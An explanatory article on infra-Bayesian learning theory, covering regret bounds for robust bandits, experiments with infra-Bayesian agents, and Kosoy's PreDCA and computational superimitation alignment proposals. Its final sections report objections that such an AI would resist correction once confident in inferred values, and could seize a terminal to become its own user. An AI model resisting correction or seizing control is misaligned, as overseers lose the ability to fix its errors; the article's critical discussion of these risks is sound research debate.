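A decision rule picks the best policy for a given belief, but an agent with a poor belief may never do well. Guaranteeing that it eventually does well requires a regret bound, which is a proved limit on how much worse a learner does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy and several co-authors have proved regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents with a Cartesian boundary, but nobody appears to have published one for an agent that uses the bridge transform.

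### Regret against a worst-case value

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that makes T decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. A model M gives a credal set of outcomes for every action a, and f^M(a) is the lowest expected reward in that set. If M is true, the agent's regret is

T · maxₐ f^M(a) − expected total reward.

A regret bound has to hold for every environment that fits the model, including one that reacts to the agent's past decisions.

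Suppose the only constraints in a true model are that the left slot machine pays at least 0.4 on average and the right one at least 0.3. The benchmark is then 0.4 per round, so an agent that always plays left has no regret, even if the right machine pays 0.9. But more than one model can be true. If the agent also considers another true model, in which the right machine pays at least 0.8, low regret requires an average of about 0.8. The agent therefore has to exploit any regularity that its hypotheses can express.

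Appel and Kosoy rejected a more demanding benchmark, the best action in hindsight, because in some problems with several steps per episode, regret against it grows exponentially with episode length.

If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million, ignoring constants. If it grows like T^(2/3), the average shortfall is about 0.01 after a million rounds.

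The framework's developers think that any proof that an AI is safe would need a regret bound. They also think an agent could be defined as an algorithm that achieves low regret over a wide range of environments. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why the bounds must not assume realizability. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may itself lie outside it. If both play such strategies, each faces an opponent they had ruled out.

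### Bandits with unpredictable outcomes

A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. The standard theory assumes that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards or that rewards depend on the arms in some regular way. In 2024, Kosoy assumed only that each arm has a fixed credal set, which the agent must learn.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the red and green times at two crossings each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant. Nobody can predict how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves, so the agent's hypotheses concern only the two averages. Its regret after N days grows roughly like √N, measured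 against the best fixed light settings for the worst possible division of trips.

The proof requires the credal set to restrict only the average outcome, and only through linear equations. The hypotheses must have finitely many parameters, which enter those equations linearly. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too quickly. Allowing only equations excludes many natural hypotheses, but Kosoy found that simple problems whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

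Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and finds the one with the highest worst-case reward. It plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially. It is pessimistic about what each hypothesis leaves open but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. The agent does well if this optimism is justified and otherwise soon gets evidence against it. When there is a clear gap between the best arm and the others, regret grows only logarithmically.

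### From single choices to episodes

Appel and Kosoy's framework also covers reinforcement learning in episodes. In that case, an "action" is a policy for a whole episode, and an "outcome" is everything that happens in the episode.

A version of the *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how difficult a problem is. It is roughly the regret that a learner still risks on models it can't distinguish from its current belief, up to an error of ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner can estimate outcomes well enough, its regret over T rounds grows at most like T raised to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound. The exact rates remain uncertain. For a coefficient that shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound about T^(1/2), ignoring the difficulty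 of estimation.

To estimate outcomes, the learner runs an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that bets against the market's forecast when the two disagree. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecast kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that bettor would eventually hold more than this total, which is impossible, so the total error is limited.

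A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast agrees with the hypothesis but is too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

For the linear bandits of 2024, the new bound still grows like √T, but it is proportional to the number of hypothesis parameters instead of its square. For episodes with H steps, S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is at most about

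H · √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). The improvement takes a long time to appear, however. After an adjustment for the different scales of reward, and without constants or logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether an efficient one could achieve a √T rate.

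### Learning in a reasonable amount of time

Kosoy and Pathak answered the corresponding question for a special class of bandits in October 2026. Their algorithm has regret of about √T and runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of T and of the length of the problem's description. In this class, the arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and linear equations connect each arm to its possible average outcomes. The set of solutions to these equations must also not be nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case with a known lower bound of √T, so no algorithm can improve on this regret by more than logarithmic factors.

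A simpler version of the algorithm shows how it works. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner is optimistic at first. The learner picks the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, plays it for n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it, which happens only about log n times. Otherwise the reward in that block falls short of the benchmark by at most about 1/√n per round. The total regret is roughly

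n + T/√n.

For a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000, which makes each term 10,000. The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough from the ellipsoid, which reduces the total to the order of 1,000. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP. This happens if the set of outcomes is a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of events), if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations include products of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis. In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.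 An efficient learner for rich hypotheses will therefore need to exploit some special structure.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agents behaved identically when there was no Knightian uncertainty, as they should.

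In one test, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its average reward can be at most 0.3 below that of the better arm in the true environment, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can fall 0.5 below. But the Bayesian agents that chose the first arm did so because the experimenters had made them certain of particular probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm.

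Another test used Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test involved a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently rated higher:

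| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on randomly drawn hypotheses, did almost as badly when they had the wrong prior. Their median regret was 595.2.

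The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster without a good prior, but its median regret in mostly safe worlds was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. An agent would accumulate a regret of 40 by choosing the weaker arm 100 times. The Bayesian agent's failure also depended on an extreme prior. The reported figures imply that the trap reduced the reward by an average of about 10 points per pull, so a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds more than about a 4% chance would also have avoided the trapped arm once it had identified which arm that was.

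The experiments used small hypothesis sets and problems in which the agent's actions had no lasting effects. None of the experiments involved the bridge transform.

### Why the bounds don't cover physicalist agents

In 2021, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* established the basic mathematics of the framework but proved no regret bounds. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that most of the work since had been on bandits, with little progress on the open problems of physicalism. The framework still had no regret bound when the 2025 revision appeared, and the later papers on regret all concern Cartesian agents.

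One obstacle is that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, once. Under one hypothesis, the left button leads to the lowest possible loss for ever and the right button to the highest. Under the other, the outcomes are swapped. Whatever the agent does, it has a high expected loss under at least one hypothesis. If it tosses a fair coin, its regret is half the maximum under both. Learning theorists call such a choice a *trap*. In a bandit or an episodic problem, the agent can try something else next time, but a physicalist hypothesis can describe the whole history of a universe, which happens only once.

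The risk of mindcrime is another obstacle to learning, since it can deter the agent from running the experiments it needs. The fair definition of counterfactuals doesn't remove this risk.

Nobody seems to have determined how much computation the bridge transform requires in general, either. Even for ten programs that each output one bit, the definition requires a test for about 10^3082 functions. Checking them one by one is impossible, but a better algorithm might not need to. Kosoy has also sketched the structure needed to extend the definition to infinitely many programs. Under a permitted rewriting, each program's new output depends on only finitely many old outputs, and each old output affects only finitely many new ones.

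### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Traps make it impossible in general to learn about physics. This is one reason Kosoy proposes that an agent keep its prior about physics and learn only about mathematics. The prior describes how physics might depend on the outputs of programs, and the agent learns those outputs, including the outputs of programs that simulate its plans.

Kosoy divides such an agent into three modules. The *Simulator* is a general-purpose computer for experiments. The *Learner* chooses which programs the Simulator runs, studies the results and writes a program for the *Controller*. After this training phase, the Controller runs that program and handles all the agent's actions and observations in the outside world.

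Suppose a rover has to cross a frozen lake or drive around it, and its prior gives a 10% chance that the ice is thin. The Learner can simulate 10,000 crossings under this prior. If losses lie between 0 and 1, this estimates the expected loss of a driving policy with a standard error of at most 0.005. Simulated crossings can't damage the real rover, so the Learner can try any policy. It can't find out whether the real ice is thin, but it can write a program that makes the rover inspect the ice first.

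Kosoy claims informally that an agent with enough computing time should have low regret if its experiments don't add to its loss. To make this precise, Kosoy compares the agent's loss for each length of training with the lowest loss any policy could achieve at that point. The average difference must approach zero as the range of training times grows. It must also be small relative to the probability that the agent exists, so that an agent can't pass merely because it is unlikely to exist.

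The Learner must choose its experiments at random, because an adversary that could predict them might make a program behave differently in those cases. But randomness causes a problem when the agent has many copies, since an event that is unlikely for each copy may be almost certain to happen to at least one of them. Kosoy therefore treats a policy leniently if its probabilities are close to those of a low-loss policy.

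The proposal also ignores the physical and moral side effects of experiments on the Simulator. Kosoy defends this with Yudkowsky's principle that a fair decision problem depends on what an agent decides, not on how it decides. Kosoy also thinks a program in the Simulator is unlikely to learn to attack the outside world during training, when the Learner has no access to outside observations.

This kind of learning departs only partly from updateless reasoning. In a counterfactual mugging, the "coin" can be an unknown mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. If the same digit decides every round, the agent eventually learns it and stops paying for the sake of the other possibility, but Kosoy expects the agent to keep paying if each round uses a new digit.

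Kosoy has not given an algorithm that meets the condition or proved that one exists. Any guarantee would also depend on the agent's fixed prior about physics. For example, a rover could meet the condition and still fall through thin ice if its prior wrongly ruled out thin ice.

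## Using the bridge transform to recognise other agents

An agent that can find its own program in a description of the world can also find other programs there, including one that represents a person. Kosoy bases a proposal for AI alignment on this ability. The AI would find the program of the person it should serve, infer that person's loss function, and minimise it better than the person could. To do this, it has to distinguish agents from the other programs the world runs.

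### Intelligence in bits

Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.6 compares the policy that a program G actually follows, written G*, with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ. The *physicalist intelligence* of G is

g(G) = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ} [ L_pol(π) ≤ L_pol(G*) ],

where L_pol is the worst-case expected loss from the complete decision rule. The probability is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as G. If one baseline policy in 1,024 does, the chance is 2^(−10), and G scores 10 bits. Each halving of the chance adds one bit.

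The score depends on the prior and the loss function. In the earlier example with a red room and a green room, suppose the baseline gives the four policies equal probability:

| Policy G follows | L_pol | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.175 | 1/4 | 2 |
| LL | 0.300 | 2/4 | 1 |
| RR | 0.550 | 3/4 | 0.4 |
| RL | 0.675 | 1 | 0 |

Even the best policy scores only 2 bits, because a random policy has a one-in-four chance of matching it. For the same reason, no program can score infinity. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior as the baseline, which gives the policy of an n-bit program a weight of at least about 2^(−n). If G is n bits long, a random policy therefore has at least about that chance of doing as well as G's, so G scores at most about n. The definition doesn't apply to AIXI, which has no finite program. Kosoy and Appel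 expect, but have not proved, that finite scores can be arbitrarily high, because a program could obtain its own code by quining and then search for a policy close to the best one.

### Inferring what an agent wants

The AI doesn't know another program's loss function in advance, and every program is perfect at doing exactly what it does. Kosoy's remedy is a penalty for complicated goals. If K(L) is the length in bits of the shortest description of a loss function L, the AI looks for the L that maximises

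g(G | L) − K(L),

where g(G | L) is G's score under L. The winning L is the best account of what G pursues, and the maximum measures how much G behaves like an agent. A rock is very good at lying still, but so are many simple policies, so it scores close to zero.

The result depends on the baseline distribution over policies. Suppose the shortest version of a program is 1,000 bits long, and the program makes 10,000 two-way choices. The loss function "0 for exactly these choices, 1 for anything else" takes about 1,000 bits to describe, because it can include the program. Under a simplicity baseline, a random policy makes the same choices with a probability of about 2^(−1,000), so the result is about 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Under a uniform baseline, the probability is 2^(−10,000) and the result is about 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, so the AI would conclude that the program's goal is to behave exactly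 as it does.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's survey of the research programme behind infra-Bayesianism, gives a Cartesian version of this measure. It replaces the probability with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent. A commenter objected that a formidable agent can have a very short program, and so a low score, if it has an astronomically long time to search for the best plan. Kosoy agreed, calling the measure a toy model and saying that a realistic one should also account for running time.

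Kosoy had also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy essentially determines its utility function. Another commenter asked about outcomes the agent would never cause, and Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was false as stated. If an agent never presses a certain button because the result would be bad, making the result even worse doesn't change its behaviour. An AI with more options than the person it serves might have to compare outcomes whose relative value the person's choices don't reveal.

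### The proposal step by step

Kosoy's first version, from 2022, was called PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI would:

1. use the bridge transform to find which programs the world runs;
2. measure which of these programs are agents;
3. identify the user among the agents;
4. infer the user's loss function.

The AI would then choose the policy with the lowest expected loss across its hypotheses, using the user's loss function under each one. These steps specify what the AI should optimise but leave open how to compute it. Kosoy hopes that a feasible algorithm could approximate the result without going through every hypothesis.

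In PreDCA, the AI looks for the user among its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. To test whether an agent H is a precursor, the AI takes the conjunction of its hypothesis with each policy H might follow. H is a precursor if the AI's program doesn't have to run under at least one of these policies. The engineer who switched the AI on is therefore a precursor, but so are a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. An agent that exists only if the AI follows a certain policy doesn't count, so the AI can't create a precursor for itself.

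The test fails if the hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer switches the AI on. Conjoining the hypothesis with any other behaviour then leaves only the zero contribution, as happened in Newcomb's problem for the agent that was certain of its own choice. Kosoy suggested also testing less specific versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's behaviour open.

PreDCA then classifies the precursors, perhaps with a rough model of human cognition. If a precursor is clearly neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI, it is probably running a simulation to deceive the AI, so the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise, the AI combines the loss functions of the human precursors.

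### From PreDCA to computational superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and changed how the AI identifies its user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that is switched on in a room with one person. The person reads everything the AI prints on a terminal, and the AI watches the person through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other observes, and no other agent has such a tight causal loop with the AI early in its history. The AI discards any hypothesis in which no agent, or more than one, meets this condition. The designers would have to set the threshold for agency carefully and keep other agents out of the room, or the AI might identify the wrong agent, such as a fly, as its user.

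The AI uses only the part of the user's life before the AI began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. It also has no reward signal to tamper with. The user's past is still enough in principle to infer a complete policy, because the AI looks for a program, and a program also determines what the user would do in situations that never arose. Several programs may fit the same past, and Kosoy suggests choosing between them by their length.

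*Superimitation* means taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals much better. But an AI can infer a loss function exactly only from an agent that already minimises it perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred loss function could cancel out the benefit of better planning. To give the AI an advantage, Kosoy mainly suggests better computing hardware, which would let it run calculations that the user can't.

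Kosoy also suggested a different way to combine the hypotheses, because minimising the average loss rules out bargains that would benefit all the possible users. The AI could instead infer each user's prior as well and look for a bargain between the users, falling back on the original policy if they can't agree.

The proposal's current name, *computational superimitation* (COSI), reflects the framework's change of name. The framework's 2025 revision matters for the proposal because a monotone AI would ignore a user's wish for some computation not to run.

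### Why a loss function can pass from one agent to another

Suppose a Cartesian AI copies the loss function of someone who enjoys walking by the sea. The loss function refers to the person's observations, so the designer has to translate it to refer to the AI's observations. The AI might then try to give itself the experience of walking by the sea, which doesn't help the person.

A loss function over computations avoids this because it doesn't refer to anyone's sensors or motors. A selfish user's loss function refers to the user's program, and still does when the AI adopts it, so the AI tries to give the user a good life. The AI still has to identify the user's program correctly, and an error there would affect everything it does.

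### Sharing the user's beliefs

An AI with the right loss function can still act badly if it believes the wrong hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore calls an AI aligned if it approximately optimises the user's utility function, evaluated using the user's beliefs. The AI can still learn more than the user knows, because it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence.

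Kosoy's argument that the AI's beliefs would match the user's relies on the conjectured agreement theorem for physicalist agents, and assumes that the two have similar priors and share most of their evidence. If someone simulated the AI's surroundings to deceive it, a convincing simulation would have to include the user, because the AI watches the user closely. A physicalist user would then also expect to be in the simulation, and would find the simulation hypothesis about as plausible as the AI does. This argument led Kosoy to think that the classifier in PreDCA was unnecessary.

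The argument has a gap if a crude simulation of the user can fool the AI without being detailed enough to count as the user. Kosoy suggests fixing this by letting the AI recognise crude simulations of agents too. Agreement also requires the user to reason like a physicalist, and it isn't clear that people do. If they are closer to Cartesian agents, the AI would have to translate their loss functions, or use a new framework that gives the user's point of view a special status. Kosoy had only a rough sketch of such a framework in 2023.

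### Weaknesses and objections

When proposing PreDCA, Kosoy listed three main concerns: the definition of a precursor might have serious conceptual holes, there was no concrete plan for building the classifier, and the AI wouldn't accept correction. Once the AI was confident that it had identified its users and their values, it would defer to them only as far as the inferred loss function required. Kosoy considers corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, too unnatural a concept to build a design on. But an AI that inferred the wrong values would resist the people trying to fix it.

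A critic of PreDCA worried that it would lock in the values of people alive today. Kosoy doesn't consider this a meaningful concern, because a user who wants future generations to decide for themselves would have a loss function that reflects that preference. The critic accepted that point but expected the design to permanently affect the future in subtler ways.

The same critic objected that the world can reveal a program's output without running the program. Suppose program P searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory. Program Q simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a computer finds that contradiction, and it outputs whether the person screams. The outputs of P and Q always match, so a world that runs P also settles the output of Q, and might seem to contain a person in pain. Kosoy replied that simulating a person involves many computations besides the scream, and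 running P doesn't settle those. This reply works only if the AI's set of programs includes those computations, because the AI can't distinguish running Q from running P by Q's final output alone.

The critic also asked whether simulators could arrange a tighter causal loop with the AI than the user has. Kosoy answered that a convincing simulation has to reproduce the AI's interaction with the user, so the user would still meet the condition. If a simulator met it too, there would be two users, and the AI would discard the hypothesis. Kosoy hopes to turn such arguments into a theorem, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure against every attack their assumptions allow.

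### What would have to come before building it

In 2026, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argued that it is nearly impossible to specify mathematically which human an AI should serve. If the designers define the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the AI could seize the terminal and become its own user. People also don't perfectly match any reasonably simple mathematical object, such as a perfectly rational agent. The essay adds that very few people understand the assumptions behind computational superimitation well enough to question them. It expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't build a superintelligence after deciding on their own that they have specified alignment correctly.

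The terminal example is weaker against Kosoy's proposal, which identifies the user from the AI's early history and uses only the user's past. The objection about rationality is harder to answer. Kosoy had replied to it in 2023 by comparing a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use in their calculations even though it isn't clear exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison shows that an approximate concept can be useful, but a powerful optimiser might exploit a small error in a loss function, whereas a small error in the centre of mass stays small.

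A commenter on *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* suggested describing the user in ordinary language, which language models understand and is far more compact than a formula. Another replied that reinforcement learning can shift the meanings of a model's words towards whatever earns reward.

Kosoy answered the essay personally and on behalf of the research organisation CORAL, but not for Appel. Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligence based on computational superimitation or a successor, but only after much more theoretical work. Researchers would first have to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, study their consequences in detail, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They would also have to build scaled-down models and examine them with interpretability tools derived from the theory. Kosoy would go ahead only if other projects were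 about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to coordinate on a pause, leaving no time for stronger validation.

Kosoy welcomes criticism from other researchers and supports a global moratorium that would also bind CORAL. Without a moratorium, Kosoy doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus and expects that one would never come. None of these conditions includes a measurable standard or an outside judge, so the people who want to build the system would decide whether the theory was ready. In 2023, Kosoy described the proposal as still informal and said it needed a rigorous toy model, then a semi-realistic one, before anyone could implement it.
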